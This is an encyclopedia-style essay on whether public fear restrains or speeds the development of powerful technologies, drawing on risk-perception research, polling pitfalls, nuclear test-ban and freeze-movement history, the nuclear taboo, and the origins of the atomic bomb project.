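# Public responses to transformative technologies: fear, restraint and national mobilisation

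## What counts as a public response to a technology

Technologies with great destructive or economic power tend to produce strong reactions in the societies that build them. Nuclear weapons, nuclear power, space rockets and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) have all drawn some mixture of protest, enthusiasm, alarm about foreign competitors and heavy state spending. Historians, psychologists and political scientists study these reactions partly to learn whether fear of a technology slows its development or speeds it up.

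It is hard to say what counts as a public response to a technology because "fear" can mean two things: fear of what the technology may do, whoever holds it, or fear that a rival will get it first or have more of it. Someone afraid of a bomb's fallout has a reason to want fewer bombs, while someone afraid of an enemy's bomb has a reason to want their own country to build more, and sooner. Many people have both fears, and if a survey measures only whether a technology worries them, it will record both as the same answer.

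*The Psychology of Public Opinion*, a review of research, lists several meanings of "public opinion", including the sum of individual opinions as measured by polls, the view of the majority, and a general consensus in society. Some scholars deny that public opinion exists. To explain what happens to a technology, it helps to distinguish three groups. The public is the population that pollsters sample, most of whom say nothing about the technology unless asked. Opinion-makers are the journalists, politicians, experts and campaigners who speak about the public or on its behalf. Decision-makers are those who can fund, license, order or stop the technology, such as presidents, legislators, generals, regulators and heads of companies. A newspaper can report that the nation is alarmed, a senator can quote the newspaper, and a president can cite the senator before anyone has polled the public.

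Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) asked in *The Social Amplification of Risk* why hazards that technical experts call minor often cause great public concern. They looked for the answer in social and cultural processes as well as individual psychology. In *Public Responses to Technological Risks*, Freudenburg and Pastor called for more attention to the institutions that manage risks, which have interests of their own.

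### Where restraint can act

Restraint means not researching, developing, deploying or using a technology, or doing so more slowly, when someone has the means and a reason to go ahead. Its opposite, acceleration, is faster development or deployment than would have happened without the public or political reaction. Restraint can act at four stages:

- Research, where scientists find out what is possible. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to applied computing.
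- Development, where engineers turn a finding into a working device. The physicist Edward Teller's plans for a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, never left the drawing board.
- Deployment, where a state or company puts the device into service. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships that the main naval powers could keep.
- Use. Britain and Germany both held poison gas throughout the Second World War and did not use it against each other in battle.

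The examples of DARPA and Teller come from Matthijs Maas's survey *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) sort weapons agreements in much the same way, but add production as a step before fielding. They count an agreement as a success only if it changes what states do, and they say that restraint is sometimes tacit, without a treaty.

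It is unclear how much of this counts as a response to fear. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a collection of case studies, uses a much narrower test. It counts only cases in which an actor expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on that actor. Poison gas would probably fail this test. Scharre and Lamberth argue that in the heat of war, armies hold back because they fear reprisal, and that international disapproval has little effect. A weapon can therefore go unused for years even if public opinion plays no part.

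The stage also affects who notices. People can see a reactor being built near their town, but few know what a laboratory is working on, and a project dropped at the proposal stage leaves little trace. Maas thinks this leads observers to underestimate how often restraint has happened, because they remember failed arms control but not the machines that were never built.

### Dread and the unknown

Cars kill and injure far more people each year than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels less safe. In the late 1970s the American psychologist Paul Slovic, with Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein and others, tried to explain such gaps by asking people to rate risks.

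*Rating the Risks* describes a study in which people ranked 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power, from least to most risky. Each person gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 200 meant twenty times as risky. They then rated every item on nine qualities. Five were about exposure, knowledge and control: whether people took on the risk voluntarily, whether those exposed understood the danger, whether science understood it, whether skill or care could avert it, and whether it was new. The other four were whether death came at once or later, whether the risk killed people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people had learned to live with it calmly or dreaded it, and how likely it was to be fatal if something went wrong.

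Many of the nine ratings were correlated. For example, risks that people took voluntarily also tended to seem familiar and controllable. The researchers therefore ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated measurements, and found two. The first, dread, covered risks that seemed catastrophic, fatal and viscerally frightening. The second, unfamiliarity (the researchers' term is "unknown risk"), covered risks that seemed new, delayed in their effects and poorly understood. Later work has repeatedly found a third factor, the number of people exposed, according to *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, but most writers use the first two.

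Nuclear power scored at or near the bad extreme on all nine scales. X-rays also involve radiation, but people judged them more familiar, more voluntary and much less dreadful. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30, while a third lay group, from a service club, ranked it eighth.

The experts the team consulted placed nuclear power much lower. By "risky" they seem to have meant the number of deaths in a year, since their scores followed estimates of that number closely. Lay people's scores followed annual deaths only loosely, and for nuclear power the difference came largely from what they thought could happen in a very bad year. Almost 40 per cent expected more than 10,000 deaths in such a year, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study of the time had estimated that the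 worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any one year. On those figures the lay estimates were far too high. But part of the disagreement was over what to count, and giving extra weight to a disaster that nobody can escape is not an arithmetical mistake.

It is often said that experts and lay people judge risk differently, but the evidence is thin. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, note that only one earlier study had tested the accuracy of the two groups, and that it used 15 experts from mixed fields. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed the nine studies then available and found little support for the idea that experts judge risk differently from other people, or more accurately. Social and demographic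 differences between the groups could explain some of the apparent gap.

The two factors have held up better. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online and found that the ranking of the 30 risks had hardly changed (rank correlation 0.83). Nuclear power came second to handguns for overall risk and had the highest dread score on the list. Involuntary and uncontrollable risks were more clearly associated with dread than in 1978, which is why "dread risk" usually means a risk that people consider catastrophic, uncontrollable and involuntary, and fear more than its expected deaths would suggest. Sokolowska and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, tested 382 people on a newer list that included global warming and fake news. They found the same two factors in the averages but only modest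 support for them in individuals' answers. They also found that people who saw a large benefit in something tended strongly to see little risk in it.

In 1978 people wanted the biggest reductions in the risks they rated highest. In the replication, for which Fox-Glassman and Weber collected answers in 2013, that link was no longer statistically significant. Their subjects rated handguns the riskiest item and on average found that level of risk acceptable, but wanted cars to be between five and eight times safer. The sample was small and American, but the result is a reason not to infer a demand for action from a measure of fear.

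### What a poll can miss

Polls come closer to politics because they record what people want done. They can mislead in several ways, and wording is the best known. In January 2003 the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, and 68 per cent did. When the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, support fell to 43 per cent. Pew's *Writing Survey Questions* presents this as an effect of wording, but it equally shows that people are more likely to support an action when the question leaves out its possible harms.

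Survey questions about technology often leave out the drawbacks of a policy. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, asked people how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation" without mentioning any drawbacks of regulation, although the same questionnaire did mention that international cooperation might reduce national sovereignty. The agree-or-disagree format also biases answers, because some respondents, especially the less educated and less informed, tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. Offering a list of answers also affects which ones people give. Pew Research Center reports that after the 2008 US presidential election, 58 per cent of voters picked the economy as their main issue from a list, but only 35 per cent named it unprompted.

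Some people who have no opinion give one anyway. The political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked Americans about laws that were obscure or did not exist, including a "Public Affairs Act of 1975" that the team had made up. Between 20 and 40 per cent offered a view, according to HuffPost, which later repeated the experiment with the polling firm YouGov. When polls ask about a new technology that most people have barely thought about, a fair share of the answers may be of this kind. Other answers reflect real but loosely held opinions. A single public event at Harvard raised the audience's average estimate of existential risk from AI by six percentage points, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Online polls that anyone may join also attract bogus respondents, the subject of Pew Research Center's *No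 Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026).

A poll question that keeps the same wording and place in the questionnaire for years is still a reasonable guide to the direction of change, even if the level on any one date is less reliable.

### Whether opinion caused the decision

Even when sound polls show that the public was afraid, the government may have cancelled a project for unrelated reasons. Maas found the motives for restraint hard to separate. In some cases cost or doubts about feasibility seem to have decided the matter, in others bureaucratic infighting or diplomacy, and in a few a real concern about risk or public pressure. One case on his list is the decline of the early electric car, which he attributes to buyers who thought petrol engines more masculine, but weak batteries would also explain it.

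Timing is the easiest thing to check. To count as an influence on a decision, a protest or shift in opinion has to come before officials have in practice made up their minds. If a government cancels a reactor a month after a march, but the previous year's budget paper already included the cut, the march fails this test. The test can also miss real influence, because leaders sometimes act to head off anger they expect. The decision then comes first, and the anger may never appear.

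Private records such as minutes, diaries and taped conversations help show whether public opinion influenced a decision, because they preserve what decision-makers said in private. In public, decision-makers have good reason to cite the people's wishes, since almost any decision looks better with popular backing, whatever the motive. Private papers can be self-serving too, but a president who complains to advisers that protest has left no choice is more credible than one who says the same on television.

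The remaining test is to compare similar countries. If two states had the same technology, similar costs and the same enemies, and only the one with the hostile public held back, public opinion probably mattered. If both held back, a common cause is more likely. Nuclear power is an obvious case to test this way, because protests against it and rising construction costs arrived at about the same time. The test is limited because there are never many countries to compare, and they always differ in more than one way.

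These tests also apply to claims that the public accelerated a technology. A claim that voters demanded a crash programme must be supported by dates, documents and comparisons, just like a claim that they stopped one.

### Four views

Peace campaigners, environmentalists and many arms control specialists believe that public fear restrains governments by making it politically damaging to build or use technologies their people dread. The Arms Control Association's *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (2020), for instance, credits public outrage with prompting the attempts at arms control that followed gas warfare in the First World War and the atomic bombings in the Second.

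Defence planners, and international relations scholars who explain states' actions by their search for security, expect frightening news about a weapon to make a government hurry to acquire it, because the government fears a rival having the weapon alone more than it fears the weapon itself.

Historians who work in government archives often lean towards the view that leaders make the decisions and merely invoke the public. In this view, presidents and ministers choose based on strategy, money or party advantage, and opinion-makers create the popular demand before or after the decision.

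In a national mobilisation, a state directs money, people and industry towards one technological goal. Politicians with such a programme to launch, and the scientists and engineers who hope to work on it, tend to expect it to create pride and common purpose as well as the technology itself.

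## The view that public fear restrains: nuclear tests and weapons

Between 1945 and 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off several hundred nuclear explosions in the open air. None of the three has done so since, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Those who believe that public fear restrains governments treat these two facts as their best evidence.

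The American historian Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the disarmament movement, makes the strongest claim. According to the Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*, he argues that public opinion, driven by the movement, was the critical factor in governments' decisions to limit, reduce or give up nuclear weapons. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf makes a more modest claim. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) used statistics and case studies to argue that protest was a significant source of US decisions to seek talks on strategic (long-range) weapons. Nina Tannenwald, another political scientist, focuses mainly on the use of nuclear weapons. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald (2005) argues that a moral prohibition on using them first took hold partly because campaigners and weaker states pressed for it, against the wishes of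 the US government.

Knopf and Tannenwald could be right even if Wittner is wrong, because a government may agree to talks while it keeps building weapons, or build thousands of weapons that it never dares to use.

### Fallout and the test ban

The bomb did not much alarm Americans at first. Shortly after the war, about 86 per cent of those surveyed approved of its use on Japan, and according to Tannenwald, radiation did not become a significant issue until the 1950s. Organised opposition began earlier in Japan. Wittner (2023) recounts that citizens' groups in Hiroshima were meeting by 1946 to commemorate the city's suffering.

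Attitudes elsewhere changed after Castle Bravo, a US hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The explosion was equivalent to about 15 million tons of TNT, some 1,000 times the Hiroshima bomb and two and a half times what its designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited atolls and on a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the danger zone the US government had announced. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. Contaminated tuna reached Japanese markets, and housewives in Tokyo began a petition against hydrogen bombs that collected more than 30 million signatures. Bravo was a warning event, meaning an accident that makes a technology's danger visible without ending the technology.

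US officials knew more about the fallout than they told the public. *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) quotes a November 1954 report in which John Bugher, a director at the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US nuclear programme, told the commission's advisers that Bravo and the tests that followed it had given everyone in the country a dose of radiation to the thyroid. The commission was also measuring fallout in human tissue through a secret study, Project Sunshine, which gathered more than 1,500 samples, many from dead children in Europe and Australia whose parents had not consented.

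Fallout had most of the qualities that Slovic and his colleagues would later link to dread and unfamiliarity. People could not see it or opt out of it, and any illness might take decades to appear. Strontium-90 worried people most because the body treats it like calcium. It passes from grass into cows' milk and from milk into growing bones, where it stays for years. By July 1953 researchers had found it in animal bones and dairy products.

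In the 1956 presidential election the Democratic candidate, Adlai Stevenson, proposed an end to hydrogen bomb tests. Mangano (2011) recalls in *Incisors in the heartland* that Stevenson called strontium-90 "the most dreadful poison in the world". He lost heavily, but public opinion was moving towards his position. In April 1957 Albert Schweitzer, the physician and Nobel laureate, broadcast an appeal against testing. Later that year American campaigners founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, which had about 130 local chapters by the following summer. Gallup found in 1957 that nearly two-thirds of Americans would support a halt to hydrogen bomb tests if all other countries, including the Soviet Union, also stopped. Many of the same people might have opposed a halt by the United States alone.

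The best-known fallout research came from St Louis, Missouri, where doctors, scientists, clergy and local activists founded the Committee for Nuclear Information in March 1958. Just over half of its 185 founding members were women, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. That August the biochemist Herman Kalckar suggested in *Nature* that countries measure strontium-90 in milk teeth. A completed tooth crown keeps a permanent record of what the child absorbed while the crown was forming, and children shed these teeth anyway. The committee began collecting milk teeth in December under the physician Louise Reiss.

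Volunteers gathered teeth through schools, libraries, churches, dentists and scout groups, and gave each child a badge that read "I Gave My Tooth to Science". A card recorded where and when the donor was born and whether the donor had been breast-fed or bottle-fed. At Washington University, the chemist Harold Rosenthal's laboratory cleaned and crushed the teeth in batches and measured the ratio of strontium-90 to calcium. The staff sorted the batches by type of tooth, among other things, because about a third of an incisor's crown forms before birth, while a second molar's forms almost entirely afterwards. Mixing the types would have combined strontium from the mother's diet with strontium from the child's. Reiss's first report, *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* (1961), drew on 20,439 teeth, and by the time the project ended in 1970 the committee had collected about 320,000.

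The table combines Reiss's early results with later ones from Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*. A picocurie is a unit of radioactivity equal to about two atomic decays a minute.

| St Louis children born | Strontium-90 in incisors (picocuries per gram of calcium) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1951 | 0.188 | Alvarez and Mangano, from Reiss |
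| Late 1954 | 0.588 | Alvarez and Mangano, from Reiss |
| 1956 | 2.19 | Rosenthal |
| 1957 | 2.79 | Rosenthal |
| 1958 | 3.46 | Rosenthal |
| Late 1963 to early 1964 | 10.6 | Rosenthal |

Popular accounts of the survey usually cite the largest increases, such as Mangano's figure of a fifty-fold rise between children born in 1950 and those born in 1963. But children lose their first incisors at about six, so in 1963 nobody could have measured the milk teeth of a child born that year. By then the survey could show a roughly seven- to fifteen-fold rise between 1951 and 1957, depending on which teeth one compares. That rise was alarming, but the survey measured exposure, not illness. The committee hoped to follow the donors' health for 10 to 15 years but never did. Estimates of the harm from fallout still differ widely. Alvarez and Mangano cite one of 15,000 fatal cancers among Americans and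 another of at least 395,000 excess deaths.

### Who persuaded Eisenhower and Kennedy

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began a moratorium on nuclear testing. The first teeth for the tooth survey arrived after testing had stopped, so the survey could not have contributed to President Dwight Eisenhower's decision, although the Missouri Encyclopedia suggests that it probably did.

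The evidence that public opinion in general influenced Eisenhower is much better. In August 1958, some advisers who wanted more weapons tests gave him enthusiastic reports of recent ones. According to Tannenwald, he answered them in private that the new weapons were tremendously powerful, but less powerful than world opinion in obliging the United States to follow certain policies.

The moratorium lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The two superpowers carried out about 175 tests in 1962, more than in any other year. The public had helped to stop the tests, but it could not prevent them from resuming once one side saw an advantage in testing again.

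The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed in August 1963, prohibiting tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Scientists had sent the tooth results to Jerome Wiesner, President John F. Kennedy's science adviser, who discussed them with Kennedy. According to a memoir that Alvarez and Mangano quote, Kennedy learned from an adviser that rain washed fallout to the ground, asked whether it was in the rain falling outside, and sat silent for several minutes. Reiss's husband Eric, also a physician, cited the build-up of fallout in people when he testified to the Senate that August. Barry Commoner, a biologist who had helped lead the St Louis campaign, later said that letters from parents had swung the Senate, because the parents could spell "strontium 90" and explain why it was dangerous.

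Commoner was not a neutral witness, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, too wide a margin for letters alone to explain. Kennedy also had strategic reasons to want a ban. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, and he hoped a treaty would make it harder for China and others to acquire the bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, supported the treaty on condition that the government kept up a vigorous programme of underground tests. Public fear probably made a treaty attractive and helped decide which tests it would cover, but it seems less likely that the treaty depended on the St Louis tooth study.

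Public fear also did not produce the full ban that SANE and others wanted. A full ban would have required inspections to tell small underground tests from earthquakes, and the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many. The two countries had carried out roughly 570 tests by the end of 1963 and carried out nearly 1,200 more, almost all underground, before they stopped in the early 1990s. This is a clear case of displacement, in which a restrained activity shifts to another place, form or actor, so that the total falls less than it seems to. Alvarez and Mangano, who admire the campaign, concede that the treaty did not slow the nuclear build-up.

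The test ban treaty ended most of the fallout that parents had feared. Rosenthal found that strontium-90 in St Louis milk reached a monthly peak of 38 picocuries per gram of calcium in June 1963, averaged 20 in the first half of 1964 and had settled at about 9 by 1967. It then fell more slowly than radioactive decay alone would predict, which Rosenthal took to mean that fresh strontium-90 was still entering the environment. France and China had not signed the treaty and kept testing in the open air, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

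The American movement shrank after 1963. Tannenwald attributes this to the Vietnam War, which drew activists away. The treaty itself must also have played a part, because many members had joined over fallout and had got what they wanted. They had feared that the tests were harming their children's bones, which missiles stored in silos did not do.

### The freeze movement

The next mass movement opposed the weapons themselves. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with checks that each complied. This "freeze" was simple enough to put on a ballot paper. Meanwhile NATO was preparing to station new American missiles in western Europe, and Ronald Reagan, who became president in 1981, seemed to have little interest in arms control. Millions of people marched in European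 capitals.

On 12 June 1982 up to a million people gathered in New York, where the United Nations was holding a special session on disarmament. That autumn ten American states voted on non-binding freeze proposals, and nine approved them. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the following May, but the Senate did not. Polls usually found about 70 per cent of Americans in favour, but support fell steeply when pollsters asked about a freeze that would leave the Soviet Union ahead, which suggests that many supporters feared the Soviet Union as well as the bomb.

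The campaign was also a contest over language. In *Political Mobilization and the Peace Movement in 1980s U.S. Society*, Kemper describes how familiar terms such as "peace" and "security" took on new meanings as influencing public opinion became more important. Reagan's own language changed early. In October 1981 he alarmed Europeans by saying he could imagine an exchange of battlefield nuclear weapons that did not lead to all-out war. In April 1982, a month after many New England town meetings had voted for the freeze, he told radio listeners that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". He repeated the line in 1984, and he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev included it in their joint statement at Geneva in 1985.

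The dates are consistent with protest having some influence on Reagan's words, but they fit much less well with the usual story about the influence of *The Day After*. Around 100 million Americans watched this television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri on 20 November 1983. Reagan saw an advance copy in October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed", but he had already been using the new language for a year and a half. Within days of the broadcast, the first of the new missiles arrived in West Germany, and surveys found little change in viewers' opinions on nuclear policy. A year later Reagan won 49 of the 50 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze.

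In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, including the ones that Europeans had marched against. Supporters of the freeze saw this as a late victory.

Sceptics credit the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles to a change in Soviet policy. They argue that if protest had been enough, the treaty should have come four years earlier. The protests were largest between 1981 and 1983, but the talks were getting nowhere, and Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983. The treaty came only after Gorbachev took power in 1985, wanting to cut military spending and improve relations with the West, and dropped his demand that the agreement also limit American missile defence. By then the marches were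 much smaller.

The timing is a serious problem for Wittner's claim but less of one for Knopf's, which concerns the US decision to negotiate. Reagan first offered to give up the new missiles in November 1981, weeks after enormous demonstrations in Bonn, London and other cities, if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own equivalents. Several of his officials liked this "zero option" because they expected Moscow to refuse it, which would let Washington calm European opinion and still deploy. Public pressure had helped to produce an offer that the US government might not otherwise have made, but it led to a treaty only after a new Soviet leader, Gorbachev, accepted it. Gorbachev had also listened to Western scientists with ties to the peace movement, so attributing the treaty to the change of Soviet leader does not completely rule out the activists' influence.

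In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Knopf (2018) later widened the search to include possible indirect connections between protest and the avoidance of war.

### The norm against nuclear use

Tannenwald (1999) defines the "nuclear taboo" as the belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, and distinguishes it from non-use itself. The usual explanation for non-use is deterrence, meaning that each side holds back because it fears retaliation. *The Nuclear Taboo* calls this account either wrong or incomplete. Deterrence does not easily explain Vietnam, for example, where the United States lost a long war to an enemy that had no nuclear weapons, although fear of how China or the Soviet Union might respond could explain part of the restraint.

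Tannenwald describes four ways in which the norm against using nuclear weapons developed. Campaigners and international organisations put pressure on governments. The Soviet Union tried to discredit nuclear weapons because the United States was ahead in them, and this aim coincided with popular feeling. The Stockholm petition against the bomb, launched by a communist-led body in 1950, quickly gathered 500 million signatures. Individual leaders also had moral objections. Finally, each crisis that passed without nuclear use made later use harder to justify.

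Several restraints on nuclear weapons began well before the mass protests. President Harry Truman ordered a halt to atomic bombing on 10 August 1945, the day after the attack on Nagasaki, and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1946 he gave custody of the weapons to a civilian agency. In 1948 a United Nations commission classed atomic bombs with chemical and biological arms as "weapons of mass destruction".

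Eisenhower's government tried to reverse this. From 1953 it planned for small "tactical" nuclear weapons as if they were ordinary munitions, and in December 1954 NATO adopted a policy of using them first if the Soviet Union attacked with conventional forces. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, spent years arguing in public that the distinction between nuclear and conventional arms was false. His private remarks to the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and military policy, show why. In October 1953 he said that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". In May 1957 he told colleagues that world opinion was not ready for the general use of nuclear weapons in local wars, and that using them would make the United States look like a ruthless military power, as Germany once had. A year later Eisenhower told Dulles that as much as two-thirds of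 the world and half of US opinion opposed the government's policy of massive nuclear retaliation.

These records are probably the best evidence for the view that fear restrains. Dulles and Eisenhower did not share the moral objection and wanted to be rid of it, yet in private they treated it as a limit on what they could do. The limit still held in 1972, when President Richard Nixon talked to his adviser Henry Kissinger about using a nuclear weapon on North Vietnam. Tannenwald regards the talk as bluff, because both men knew that other people's beliefs constrained them.

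But the fallout protests cannot have created the taboo, because Dulles complained about it in October 1953, five months before Castle Bravo and several years before SANE. The protests may have strengthened it, and Tannenwald's earlier causes can account for its beginnings, but mass fear is then one cause among several. She also acknowledges that chance played a considerable part, and that the taboo might never have formed if Eisenhower had been president before Truman.

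Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues instead that non-use is a tradition based on prudence, since leaders worry about setting a precedent that others could later follow against them. Tannenwald replies that leaders themselves spoke of a taboo and felt a sense of obligation. The two accounts are hard to separate in Dulles's case, because his prudence came from fear of other people's moral judgement. He gave the example of Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, whose religious convictions led him to think such weapons wrong.

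### Whether the public would object

If the norm against using nuclear weapons depends on the public, we would expect the public to support it. Since the mid-1950s, most Americans have told pollsters that their country should not use nuclear weapons first. In the past 15 years, researchers have tested this opposition harder by giving people a reason to use the bomb and seeing whether they still refuse.

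In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave Americans a scenario in which the United States could destroy a terrorist group's nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria with either conventional or nuclear missiles. They varied how likely each kind was to succeed. About one person in five preferred the nuclear strike when both had the same chance, rising to about half when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work. They concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear use and judges it mostly by military usefulness. Opponents of the nuclear strike seemed to fear mainly that it would encourage other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. That finding supports Sagan's emphasis on prudence more than Tannenwald's on morality.

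Two of the three then designed an experiment to resemble Truman's choice in 1945. In July 2015 a representative sample of Americans read about a war with Iran in which the United States could either continue a ground invasion, in which 20,000 American soldiers would die, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. Different groups read different versions of the attack. When a nuclear bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, 56 per cent preferred it to the invasion. The figure rose to 67 per cent for conventional bombs that would kill the same number, according to *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, part of a later debate over the results. The 11-percentage-point gap gives some idea of how much extra reluctance the word "nuclear" produced.

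A third group read that the nuclear bomb would kill two million civilians, and most of them preferred the invasion. Yet when the researchers asked whether people would approve if the president ordered the strike anyway, about 60 per cent said they would, whether it killed 100,000 people or two million, according to CISAC's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*. Sagan and Valentino (2017) took these results as evidence that Americans have not developed a moral taboo against either using nuclear weapons or killing civilians.

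The options offered strongly affected the answers. In another version, respondents could choose an agreement that ended the war and let Iran's supreme leader stay on as a spiritual figure without political power. War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* reports that 41.1 per cent chose the deal and 40.3 per cent still chose the nuclear strike, which no longer had majority support.

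Other scholars objected to the method. In 2020, Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the question about conventional bombing, with variations that asked about international law and ethics. They found that Americans strongly believe it is wrong to target civilians, and concluded that in a realistic case most would probably oppose the attack. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) criticised such studies for using fictitious scenarios without real political stakes, and based their own experiment on Donald Trump's statements about nuclear weapons during the 2016 election campaign. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an essay on why states have not used the bomb, accepts that the surveys are an impressive if contested body of evidence, but calls them theoretically problematic as a guide to past or future restraint.

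Dulles worried less about American opinion than about foreign opinion, as did the officials who wrote NSC 68, a secret US strategy paper of 1950. Schwartz (2024) notes that they expected Americans to rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, but thought a larger share of people abroad, especially in western Europe, would doubt that it was just. Schwartz tested this idea with survey experiments in the United States and India, varying which country carried out a nuclear attack. In a summary for Lawfare, he reports that people supported a strike by an allied or partner country as readily as one by their own government, and that between 37 and 54 per cent supported nuclear use by a foreign state. However, none of the hypothetical targets had nuclear weapons, and India today is a poor proxy for West Germany or Japan in the 1950s, so officials of that time may still have judged allied opinion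 correctly.

Together, the experiments make it doubtful that American voters would stop a president who had decided on a nuclear strike against a weaker enemy during a war. They do not contradict the records from the 1950s, because Dulles's belief about how people would react restrained him, and such a belief can restrain a government even if it is mistaken. But this restraint is fragile, since a president who reads the surveys might stop believing that the public would object.

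### Where fear had little effect

Protest in 1977 and 1978 seemed to stop the neutron bomb, a small warhead that released more radiation and less blast than others. Opponents feared that it would make nuclear war seem more acceptable, and after an outcry on both sides of the Atlantic President Jimmy Carter decided not to go ahead with it. Tannenwald finds the episode hard to explain without a taboo, since the neutron bomb was hardly more inhumane than the far larger warheads already in service. But the protest delayed production only briefly, as Reagan ordered it in 1981. Its lasting effect was to keep the warheads out of Europe, and the United States stored them at home.

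Protest had even less effect on the number of warheads. The world had roughly 33,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 and more than 60,000 in 1986, after two of the largest protest movements of the century. The American stockpile peaked in 1967, then shrank through a decade when few people protested, as the armed forces retired older weapons. The deepest cuts came in the 1990s, after the Cold War had ended and the movement was again small. If public fear had governed the size of arsenals, the reductions should have come during or soon after the protests.

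Soviet weapons did most to raise the total after the late 1960s, and Soviet citizens could not organise freely against them. National Institute for Public Policy (2025) argues that disarmament activism is much more likely to affect democracies than dictatorships, which would put democracies at a disadvantage. Moscow joined the 1958 moratorium and both treaties, so autocracies can accept limits. However, they seem to do so for their own reasons, and Western protest mattered mainly by making Western governments more willing to offer terms.

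Public fear most affected what leaders said in public and matters that people could see or feel, such as fallout in milk or a missile base near their town. It probably also made the use of nuclear weapons less likely, at least in the 1950s, when officials recorded their frustration with the public's fear. It had little effect on the number of warheads or on underground testing, because the harm was out of sight and any government that stopped first risked falling behind its rival.

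## The view that fear of a rival accelerates: the atomic and hydrogen bombs

Defence planners reason that the more terrible a weapon is, the worse it is to lack it when an enemy has it. A government can rarely be sure that its enemy has held back from building it, so a scientist who warns that a single bomb could destroy a city also gives the government a reason to build one.

The argument applies even to a government that only wants to deter an attack, since it still needs a weapon to do so. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, made this case to Congress in January 1946. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), he saw only two choices, an enforceable world agreement to outlaw atomic weapons or supremacy for the United States and its dependable allies. If such weapons were going to exist, he said, "we must have the best,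 the biggest and the most".

### From Einstein's letter to the Manhattan Project

Fear of a German bomb first led to an attempt at restraint. In February 1939, soon after chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had fled Nazi Germany, asked the French physicist Frédéric Joliot not to publish research on fission. Joliot refused and published in March. Almost 100 papers on fission had appeared by the end of the year, according to *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), a study of American public opinion and arms control.

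Szilard then took the opposite approach and helped to draft a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. The letter said that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Roosevelt set up an advisory committee that October, but its first research grant was only $6,000. The large programme came two years later, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb could be ready in time to affect the war. Fear of Germany gave Roosevelt a reason to want the bomb, but he did not commit large sums until experts told him that it would probably work.

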